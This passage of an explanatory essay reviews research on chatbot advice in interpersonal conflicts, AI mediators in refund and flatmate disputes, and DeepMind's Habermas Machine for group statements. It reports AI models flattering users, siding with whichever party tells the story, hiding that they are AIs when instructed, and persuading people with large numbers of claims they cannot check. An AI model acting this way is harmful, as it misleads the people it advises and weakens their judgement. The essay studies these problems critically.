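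*ELEPHANT* uses a test that depends less on the forum's standards. A model with unusual moral views might disagree with the forum, but it should side with the same party whoever tells the story. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers had won the forum's vote and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. They then asked 11 models for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48 per cent of the pairs.

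One weakness of this test is that the models could choose only between "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole", so they couldn't say that both parties had a point. Another is that 52 per cent of the rewritten posts had lost important details, according to *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, cleared both parties 49 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the same company's V3.

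The models in both papers were current in 2025 or earlier. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in April and May 2026 with 1,000 of the paired conflicts and four newer models. They used both the public apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use to send prompts to a model. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

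| Model | Public app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Through the API, three of the four models had rates far below the earlier average of 48 per cent. In the apps, their rates roughly doubled, and only Gemini's stayed well below that average. Klem and Peters suggest that the apps may do worse because companies instruct them to be warm and supportive, although their study could not show which feature caused the difference. Companies change these products quickly, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default during the weeks of testing. The figures therefore describe only that period, but they show that the problem persisted in models newer than those of 2025.

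Klem and Peters also measured softer kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting the user's description of a situation without question. These measurements are less reliable because GPT-4o did the scoring. In a sample of 100 answers, it labelled 53 as accepting the user's description, while two human raters labelled 31 and 36. The verdicts in the table didn't need scoring because each model gave them directly.

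### Remedies

Warning users is the easiest remedy, and lawmakers in some US states have considered it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI. For the third group, the banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group also read that such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

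The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their belief in its objectivity and their wish to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. People also felt just as understood and cared for as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the warnings failed.

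A larger study might find a small benefit, though hardly one big enough to rely on. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore any improvement below 0.15 standard deviations. For the feeling of being in the right, the margin of error for both explicit warnings reached about 0.2, which is above that threshold.

Changing the chatbot's tone doesn't look promising either, because warm and neutral replies had the same influence in the first experiment. This partly addresses Meng's worry about empathy, since a developer might be able to keep the friendly manner and change only the content. But the two may be hard to separate in practice, as Klem and Peters cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic.

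Other remedies would bring the absent person's point of view into the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies were less likely than disapproving ones to mention that point of view, which might explain part of their effect. People who read the disapproving replies were more willing to repair the relationship, but those replies also told them they were wrong, and the experiments can't separate the two influences. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that chatbots include several perspectives in their answers, or ask questions before giving a view, but they did not test either idea.

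*ELEPHANT* tested some changes to the models and prompts. It rewrote users' questions in the third person, so that the prompt no longer showed which party was asking, and trained models further on preferred answers. It also tried models that others had tuned for truthfulness. It describes the results as mixed, and adds that users may want a sympathetic answer in some situations. These tests did not measure what people did after reading the answers, so even a clear success would have shown only that the models' text had improved.

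*ASIDE* (2026) instead had pairs of people reconstruct a conflict they had been through together. The AI guessed what each person had been thinking at each step, and both could correct its guesses. One participant said this helped her understand how her partner had arrived at each response. Another said the AI made the conflict sound more severe than it had been, and a third found its guesses superficial. These participants' impressions don't establish that the exercise repaired anything. The exercise also requires both people to take part, so someone consulting a chatbot alone can't use it.

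### When both colleagues ask separately

The studies above tested either one person at a time or pairs of written accounts, never two colleagues in the same dispute, so what follows is inference. Suppose the design lead also consults a chatbot that evening, and describes the changing requirements but leaves out that she lent her best designer to another project. If the two leads' accounts worked like the paired forum posts, ChatGPT-5.3 would clear both of them nearly half the time. Those posts had a clear wrongdoer, however, and the chance could be higher or lower in a quarrel like this one, where both leads share the blame.

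Each lead would then come to the manager's meeting more certain and a little less willing to give way. One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* said that ChatGPT's agreement made him more confident, and that he told the other person they could ask the chatbot. If both leads did this, each could truthfully report that an apparently neutral adviser had agreed with them. An adviser that had heard both accounts would find it harder to tell each of them what they wanted to hear, which is one reason to consider AI as a mediator.

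Close supervision gives little protection here. Both leads approve every step they take, but the advice has already affected the judgement they use to do so. The design lead could have pointed out what was missing from the engineering lead's account, but she was not part of his conversation. The manager has nothing to review, because the chatbots sent no messages and changed no dates. She sees only that both leads have become more stubborn since yesterday, and she may put that down to their characters.

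The two leads would find the contradiction in a few minutes if they compared their conversations. But that would mean revealing what they had written about each other, which people in the middle of a quarrel are unlikely to do willingly.

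## Mediation between two people in a dispute

A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. A mediator would hear both team leads, so each could supply what the other left out. If the leads can't agree on terms, the dispute stays unresolved.

An AI mediator looks safer than an AI that decides the outcome, because nothing takes effect until both sides agree. It can still influence them a good deal by choosing when to speak, whose complaint to restate and which offers to suggest. The two people would approve the final terms, but they might reach those terms through AI messages that nobody had checked.

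### A refund dispute with an AI in the middle

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) is the most direct test so far. In it, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies.

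An AI mediated 55 of these disputes and an untrained person mediated 50, while 59 had no mediator. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer in all of them, and the sellers learned this only in the debriefing. The researchers chose an AI buyer because they wanted disputes that needed a mediator, and human buyers often stay calm.

The AI mediator used two models. After each message from the buyer or seller, the small GPT-5 mini read the conversation and scored the need to intervene from 1 to 10. Its instructions listed reasons to intervene, such as personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding and unreasonable demands. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message and sent it to both sides. Nobody approved these messages before the seller read them. Because the small model is faster, the disputants didn't have to wait for GPT-5 when no message was needed. The human mediators worked from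 the same instructions, and both they and the AI could see how much each side said it cared about each issue.

After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away. Sellers received a basic payment of $3.50 and could earn a bonus of up to $3, but they lost the bonus if they walked away.

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
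| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | none | 6.2 |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | none | 7% |

The experiment did not show that any kind of mediation affected the number of agreements. If the mediator made no difference, gaps in the impasse rates at least as large as those observed would appear about half the time (p = .53). More than half of the disputes ended in impasse, compared with about one in five in the researchers' earlier collection of disputes, where people played both sides.

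The AI did better at calming the sellers' language. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each seller's messages for several emotions on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them, while the score for joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither score changed significantly around the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in. However, the difference between the three conditions was not significant for joy and compassion.

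These emotion scores are only partly reliable. When the researchers compared them with human ratings of 50 messages, the correlation was 0.58 for anger but 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Fear and anger contributed most to the drop in negative emotion, so part of the drop depends on fear scores that barely correlated with human ratings. The fall in anger is more believable, though it wasn't quite significant on its own (p = .07).

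The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in what they wrote. In one message, the AI proposed two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise briefly, and the seller would remove the review and give a 20 per cent store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at his own cost for a full refund, and both would update their reviews. A typical human mediator wrote that both sides would have to make some compromises. The human mediators had the same information about priorities but rarely used it to propose an offer.

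### Why joint points do not measure fairness

Hale and Gratch also measured how good the outcomes were. Each seller divided 100 points among the four issues before the dispute began. The buyer always had 57 points on getting a refund, 16 on having the seller's review withdrawn, 14 on keeping his own review and 13 on an apology. On average, sellers put 38.9 points on refusing a refund, 30.3 on having the buyer's review withdrawn, 15.7 on keeping their own and 15.1 on an apology. Each side's score was then:

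score = sum over the issues of (weight × level achieved)

The level runs from 0 for a side's worst result on an issue to 1 for its best, and a partial refund counts as 0.5 for both. Both sides score zero if either walks away. With the average seller and no apologies, three possible deals work out as follows:

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews kept | 42.5 | 35.2 | 77.7 |
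| Partial refund, both reviews withdrawn | 44.5 | 49.8 | 94.3 |
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn | 73.0 | 30.3 | 103.3 |

Withdrawing the reviews helps both sides, which is the kind of trade a good mediator looks for. The buyer gives up 14 points to gain 16, and the seller gives up 15.7 to gain 30.3. Raising the partial refund to a full one gives the buyer another 28.5 points and takes about 19.5 from the seller. The joint total rises, but the seller ends with less than in the first deal.

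A mediator that aimed only for joint points would therefore press the average seller to give a full refund, regardless of who was right about the listing. The measure also rewards exaggeration. If the two team leads knew that the AI used this measure, each could get a better deal by exaggerating how much they cared about what they most wanted. Even priorities that people report honestly may change during a dispute, since the sellers' priorities before and after correlated only moderately (0.58).

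The researchers expected a mediator to matter most where the two sides wanted different things. They measured this difference, or integrative potential, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' lists of weights, which is 0 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions. It is only about 0.08 for the buyer and the average seller, but about 0.59 for the buyer and a seller who puts 70 points on the buyer's review and 10 on each other issue. The deal that hurt the average seller, a full refund with both reviews withdrawn, gives this second seller 70 points, compared with 15 for a partial refund with both reviews kept.

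Sellers gained more points with the AI than with human mediators as this potential rose (p = .04). The result for joint points narrowly missed significance (p = .056), and the result for buyers was not significant (p = .16). The analysis left out the unmediated disputes, so it can't show that the AI was better than no mediator. An impasse counted as zero, so the scores reflect both whether people agreed and how good their agreement was.

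### From a jersey to a missed deadline

Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* that nobody could say how well language models mediate until a study placed one between two human disputants. Hale and Gratch came closer a few months later, but only one of the two disputants was human. An AI buyer may respond either more or less readily to another AI's suggestions than an angry human customer would.

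The human mediators were beginners, so beating them is little evidence that AI would beat trained ones. In *Creative Tension*, Wake cites a British study in which nearly three-quarters of people who had been through mediation said it had fully or largely resolved their conflict. That figure can't be compared directly with the experiment, and Wake quotes it while promoting a mediation service, but it suggests that professionals would be harder to beat.

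A bigger obstacle to using these results at work is that the mediator could see both sides' lists of priorities. No such lists exist for the two team leads, and either lead might leave out what matters most when talking to a mediator. The seller and buyer were also strangers in a text chat who had no reason to deal with each other again, whereas the two leads have another release to deliver together.

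### Choosing when to speak and what to say

Other researchers have judged the mediator's messages separately from the outcome. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, wrote 50 short disputes, each with four messages between the parties. For each dispute, a person and GPT-4o each chose up to three kinds of intervention from a list of 13 in a Canadian government guide. The list includes helping the parties understand each other's views, suggesting a break and proposing a solution. Evaluators who did not know whether a person or GPT-4o had made each choice preferred GPT-4o's in 22 disputes and the person's in 19, and rated them equal in nine.

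GPT-4o had a larger lead in writing messages. It wrote them for the interventions the people had chosen, and evaluators rated its messages better than the people's in 60 per cent of cases and at least as good in 84 per cent. The people misunderstood the dispute more often and sometimes said who was at fault. But Tan and colleagues wrote and judged the material themselves, and none of them had mediation training or spoke English as a first language. They acknowledge that they may have given smooth grammar too much weight.

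In one of their examples, Party B had posted a picture of Party A and mocked A for objecting. The human mediator told B to delete it, saying that keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that both would find funny, and the evaluator preferred this message. If the human mediator was right about the law, GPT-4o's pleasant tone concealed that it had treated A's right as a preference to balance against B's.

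Hale, Kim and colleagues also found that observers liked an AI's interventions. Of 106 people who compared a novice's intervention with GPT-4's in a recorded dispute, 71 chose GPT-4's. The researchers then collected 98 live disputes in which people played both the disputants and the mediator. The disputants settled 81 per cent of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators nevertheless thought more highly of their own performance than the disputants did.

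The same 98 disputes were split by how closely the novices intervened at the points where GPT-4o would have. In the more similar half, 11 per cent ended in impasse, compared with 29 per cent in the less similar half. This link with timing was not quite significant (p = .08), although a separate comparison of the reasons for intervening was significant. The link may partly reflect how hard the disputes were. In a calm conversation, neither the novice nor the model has a reason to intervene, so their timing matches, and the parties settle anyway.

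Tan and colleagues' evaluators marked people down for proposing very specific solutions, while Hale and Gratch think specific trade-offs may explain their AI's better results. Mediators themselves disagree about this. Some only help the parties talk, while others suggest terms, which is called evaluative mediation. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), twelve students worked through a scripted disagreement with an AI mediator and said it softened the argument and made it easier to concede. The paper also describes a drawback of the second approach, concluding that the more actively such an AI guides a team, the more people question its neutrality.

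### Preparing one side before the meeting

Professional mediators often talk to each side alone before a joint session. But in a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34 per cent had no substantial conversation beforehand in civil cases, and 61 per cent had none in family cases. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), which cites the survey, describes an AI built to hold these preliminary conversations.

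In the first study, 38 students imagined a conflict with two flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and the other 18 talked to a professional mediator. The AI consisted of several GPT-4o modules. One estimated the student's priorities, another held the conversation, a third approved or rejected each reply before the student saw it, and a fourth wrote a report for a human mediator.

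Trust in the mediator rose by a similar amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Students in both groups also became more confident of reaching an outcome that suited everyone. Only those who had talked to a professional became significantly more confident about negotiating, and neither group felt better prepared to understand the other side. The AI guessed the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

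The AI also flattered the students, affirming what they had said in about 37 per cent of its messages, compared with 19 per cent for the professionals. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (+0.20) and less important after talking to a professional (−0.36). The groups were small, but as with advice to one side of a quarrel, the danger is that the preparation leaves a person less ready to give way.

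The checking module rejected only 2.6 per cent of the messages, because each compliment was acceptable by itself, although together they were excessive. A manager who approved an agent's messages one at a time could miss the same pattern. Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the AI challenged vague answers, asked how the flatmates might see things and tested unrealistic hopes. They also made the checker stricter. In a second study with 22 students, affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent and the checker rejected 22.2 per cent.

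The improvement may have weakened the rise in trust, which was no longer significant. The studies did not compare the two versions directly, and the flatmates were fictional, so no participant went on to negotiate with anyone. The AI also had instructions not to mention that it was an AI unless the student asked, which affects how to read the trust scores. Bergen and Kraus propose the system as support for human mediators, not as a replacement.

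### No field trial in a workplace

No field trial of an AI mediator in workplace disputes appears to have been published by October 2026. *AI and Human Guidance in Labor Conciliation* (Seira, 2025) describes the nearest project, a trial set up with Mexico City's Conciliation Center. Seira planned to include more than 4,000 dismissed workers who had to meet their former employers before going to court. Some workers would get no extra information, some would get a short video about their rights, and others would get the video plus explanations from a law student or a language model. The planned measures include whether the worker and employer settle and for how much.

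Seira's entry in a public trial registry dates from November 2025 and gives no results. The AI informs one side before the meeting, and a human conciliator handles the meeting itself, so even a good result would not show that an AI can mediate.

Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that pilots of an AI mediator from the company Dyspute.ai are just beginning to produce data from real cases. The company hopes to work with courts and state agencies later, but does not expect courts to be the first to adopt the mediator.

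### What practising mediators object to

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 professional mediators, nine of whom specialise in workplace conflicts. Sixteen were interested in an AI that assisted them discreetly during sessions. The experiments leave out much of the work the mediators described.

Much of mediation concerns what people do not say. One mediator described someone who insists on turning the temperature down but may really be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia. Thirteen of the 21 mediators hold private meetings with each side, where people can admit things without losing face in front of someone they distrust. Rowe (2026) argues in *Comparing a Human Mediator with a Mediationbot in Discernment* that employees may also censor themselves about status, shame or fear of retaliation, especially in a system their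 employer controls. Rowe gives no data for this, and according to the document, an AI drafted it with Rowe's assistance.

People could also be more open with an AI than with a human. Wake cites a survey in which 34 per cent of Americans said they would be comfortable telling a chatbot, rather than a human therapist, about their mental health. But they may not be as comfortable with a system their company runs. Bergen and Kraus tested part of this objection by having their AI find out people's priorities in a private conversation, but the disputes were about chores and quiet hours, which give people little to hide. Hale and Gratch didn't test it, because they gave the mediator the priorities.

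Power imbalance is a harder objection. One divorce mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about a husband who wanted his wife out on the street, and the mediator argued with him until the terms were fair. An AI instructed to stay neutral and reach a voluntary agreement might have helped the couple sign the husband's original terms. Resolution Systems Institute's *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* warns that AI tools do not by themselves correct such imbalances, and slides from a 2026 panel at UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, raise the question of whether unequal access to AI creates new ones. Neither Hale and Gratch nor Bergen and Kraus gave one side power over the other in their studies. In the office dispute, the design lead might give in because the engineering lead has lunch with the director every week.

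A simulation suggests that a company counting only settlements could fail to notice when people are giving in. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, simulated more than 14,000 mediations of 330 real civil disputes from China, with language models playing every participant. When all the parties were told to put the others' interests first, they accepted the proposed settlement in 97 per cent of cases, but their average satisfaction was only 53 out of 100. When all of them looked for solutions that served both sides, acceptance was 99 per cent and satisfaction 61. The satisfaction is simulated, however, and the legal experts who rated it for comparison agreed with one another only weakly.

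Culture affects how people express disagreement. In an article for SHRM, the human resources association, the mediator Ellen Kim and the lecturer Mo-Yun Lei Fong (2026) argue that language models default to Western directness and can ignore the need to save face. They cite research on *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness, which found that leading models responded correctly only 34 to 42 per cent of the time. They want someone who knows the culture to review AI scripts before a mediation. The experiments don't address this objection. Hale and Gratch recruited only in the United States, and they warn that both the mediator and the emotion scores could go wrong in disputes between people from different cultures.

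The experiments don't test confidentiality either. In *Another Voice in the Room* (2026), the mediator Julia Burns describes realising during a session that an AI was present and had not signed the confidentiality agreement. Solicitors Journal's *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* points to automatic transcripts and uploaded documents that a provider may keep. At work, the employer might hold the records, so the engineering lead would have good reason not to mention his programmer's resignation.

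One mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed imagined supervising AI-led sessions by reading the transcripts and stepping in only when something went wrong. Another had already seen talks stall after an AI suggested a settlement figure and the parties fixed on it, a problem that this kind of supervision would catch too late.

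## Drafting a statement that a divided group will accept

The dispute over the missed deadline also affects the two leads' teams, who will have to follow whatever rule comes out of it. A mediator can keep working with two people until both agree, but in a larger group someone has to write a statement, and some members will usually have wanted a different one.

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate, to draft statements that a divided group will accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The experiments date from 2023 and used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that is now several generations old.

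### From private opinions to a revised text

A group usually had five members, who never spoke to one another. For each question, they had five minutes to write their opinions in private, and wrote 65 words on average. A version of Chinchilla that the researchers had trained on well-liked group statements then wrote 16 candidate statements.

A smaller reward model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the 16 candidates. Unlike a chatbot's usual reward model, it made a separate prediction for each person. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeated this procedure to produce several winning statements, which the members then ranked. The same voting rule combined their actual rankings to choose the group's first statement.

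Next, each member privately wrote a critique of that statement. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, which the members ranked. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the winning revision. The whole round took about 15 minutes.

Members preferred the revised statement in 64 to 68 per cent of these final choices, depending on the set of groups. They might have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new statements incorporated them. Members ranked the statements that incorporated critiques higher, so the critiques improved the text.

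### The vote and the minority

Suppose three engineers and two designers have to choose a rule for handing over designs. Under rule A, designs are due on a fixed date, whatever has changed. Under B, engineering stops changing the requirements ten days before the designs are due. Under C, the teams drop fixed dates and review progress together every week.

| Choice | Three engineers | Two designers |
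|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | B | C |
| Third | C | A |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs and picks the option that beats all the others, if there is one. If three of five people rank statement A first and the other two rank it last, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2 and wins, even if nobody ranks B last.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest win. It also prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model has written all 16.

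Other rules would choose B. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, gives B seven points, A six and C two. A rule that considers only the least satisfied member would also pick B. But the engineers could defeat B under the Borda count by pretending to like it least, which would give A six points, C five and B four. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2026 essay by Tessler, Evans and colleagues at DeepMind and several universities, gives a similar reason for using rankings. An earlier version of the system added up how strongly each person was likely to agree, which can reward people who exaggerate.

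In the experiments, the vote was only one influence on how the minority fared, because the candidates could be compromises and the minority could object in its critiques. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured the result with a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. For each question, they drew a line between a plain "disagree" statement and a plain "agree" statement and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then estimated the weight w in

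position of group statement = w × minority opinions + (1 − w) × majority opinions

The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and its weight in the first statements was also 0.29. The critiques moved the text towards the minority, raising its weight to 0.36 in the revised statements.

This measure shows which way a text leans, but not whether the outvoted members thought it was fair. It is also rough, since the positions it gave people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of their positions. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority view. The revised texts leaned towards the minority, but opinions more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

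### Amateur mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators were not professionals. They received instructions on writing a good group statement and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Neither they nor the machine got critiques or a chance to revise.

The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but members endorsed the machine's more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The machine also wrote them in seconds, while the mediators took minutes.

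People preferred the AI's statements by only a small margin, and the human mediators could not ask questions, which a professional would do first. In practice, the AI's speed would matter more, because two teams that would never hire a mediator to write a handover rule might still spend 15 minutes on a draft with an AI.

### How far opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues also asked people which side they were on before and after the discussions. They scored agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20, a 4–1 split 60 and a unanimous group 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

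Agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won, so seeing a shared text may matter more than whether a person or the machine wrote it.

People's own reports suggest that their views moved modestly. After 60 per cent of rounds they said their view had not changed, and after 30 per cent they said it had moved towards the group's. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as what better expressed their current view. Some may have found that the machine's wording expressed their existing view better than their own had.

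The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Endorsement and the rise in agreement were similar to those in the earlier groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

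When separate groups shift in the same direction, the AI might be pushing them. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" moved further that way, and found no significant link (p = .15). This is somewhat reassuring, but a test on 200 people could miss a small bias. The assembly also heard no expert evidence, whereas real assemblies do.

A year later, Palomo Hernández noted in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the public still had no access to the machine and that only its designers had tested it. The 2026 essay mentions early promising results from a similar tool that helps to write Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checks on the social network X. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people can't keep reading, writing and returning as a discussion develops. But members of a group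 find out that a draft misrepresents them by reading and ranking the drafts. If their representatives did that too, the engineering lead might not see the handover rule until his representative had agreed to it.

### Objections from political theory

In May 2025 *Science* published a letter by the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg. According to MINT Research's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worry that people trusted the system because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. In the handover example, designers who hear that a neutral machine chose rule A may not realise that another reasonable voting rule would have chosen B.

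DeepMind's essay raises nearly the opposite worry, that people will reject a fair result because an algorithm produced it. It recommends that designers explain how such a system works and let participants see and correct its predictions of their preferences, which would help with both problems. In the experiments, participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but not how it had chosen them. They also never saw the candidate statements that lost the simulated vote. If the reward model wrongly predicted what a member would like, that member could not tell.

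Palomo Hernández objects to the idea of democracy built into the machine. Participants write twice and rank twice, alone, so they never have to defend a view or answer someone else's argument. DeepMind's researchers used a language model to help choose the questions and remove those likely to provoke offensive comments. Above all, the process has to end with a statement, so a group can't conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández argues that for Habermas himself, people must be open to agreement when they debate, but the debate hasn't failed if they don't reach it.

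Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could bring its own questions, and the charge that the machine maximises total satisfaction fits the earlier version better than the one that uses rankings. In their essay, the researchers respond to the objection about forced agreement by saying that a statement can record disagreement, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They also suggest that people may accept a result they dislike because the process was fair. That answers part of the objection, but the developers trained the system on endorsement and did not reward it for finding that a group should stay divided.

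The essay accepts much of the point about people never meeting. Private input spares people the pressure to conform, but the essay says it also largely removes the chance to build trust and empathy. Without trust, it says, a plan everyone supports in principle may fail in practice. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the study, argues that AI should strengthen these human and relational parts of deliberation.

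Human mediators can handle five opinions but not a thousand. The main hope in the essay is that the machine could in principle handle that many by combining the statements of a hundred groups of ten, then combining the results again. But statements written to please very large groups might become bland, and people would struggle to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions included some that nobody had expressed.

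### Endorsing a text and settling a conflict

Endorsing a statement only means agreeing with it, but to settle a conflict, people also have to change what they do and keep to the change when it becomes inconvenient. The five members of a Habermas Machine group rated a statement on a question of national policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. They did not have to carry out the policy or work together afterwards.

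Suppose the machine gives the five colleagues this statement: "Both teams share responsibility for realistic deadlines and will communicate changes early." All five could endorse it, but the engineers may read it as a promise that designs will arrive on time, and the designers as a promise that requirements will stop changing. The first late change would restart the quarrel and add a complaint about a broken agreement.

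Rule B is harder to endorse because the engineers have to give something up. It is also more useful, since anyone can check whether engineering changed the requirements within the ten days. A system that selects for endorsement may favor the vaguer sentence. This is a risk rather than an observed result, since Tessler and colleagues found that the machine's statements were informative in small groups. However, they did not test whether the statements would hold up once people had to act on them.

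Agreeing on wording can still help. The two teams might find that they both want fewer last-minute changes and disagree only about who should bear the cost. That would give the manager a narrower question to settle.

### Reconciliation or persuasion

An AI could also produce agreement by persuading the minority to change their minds. If it convinced both designers to accept rule A, the agreement score would rise from 20 to 100, just as it would if all five had worked out a rule that suited everyone.

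*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a practical concern. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, without knowing which it was. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

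The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that limit and about 12 with it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

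When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on donations. An agreement that depends on persuasion may therefore seem solid in the meeting but mostly disappear by the next release.

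The Habermas Machine writes a group statement rather than arguing with anyone, and a statement of 126 words is too short to overwhelm a reader with claims. The more strongly members endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later positions followed what the others had originally thought, which suggests that people influenced one another through the text. But reading the others' opinions directly had changed nothing, so something about the group statement made the difference. It may have shown people a compromise they hadn't seen, or it may just have been well written. The study measured views only straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

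We can distinguish reconciliation from persuasion by checking whether relations improved even where opinions stayed the same. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. That person supervised the assistant closely and could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The partner rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. Agreeing on a handover rule takes more than better relations, because somebody has to give way.

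Changing someone's mind is sometimes acceptable. A designer who learns why engineering needs a fixed date, for example, may reasonably come to prefer one. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes DeliberationBench, a benchmark that uses deliberative polls as its standard for acceptable influence. In these polls, people receive balanced information and discuss it before giving their opinions again. No such standard exists for a dispute between two teams, but the manager could ask each team to explain the other's reasons in terms the other would accept, and ask everyone again a month later whether they still support the rule.

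### In a company

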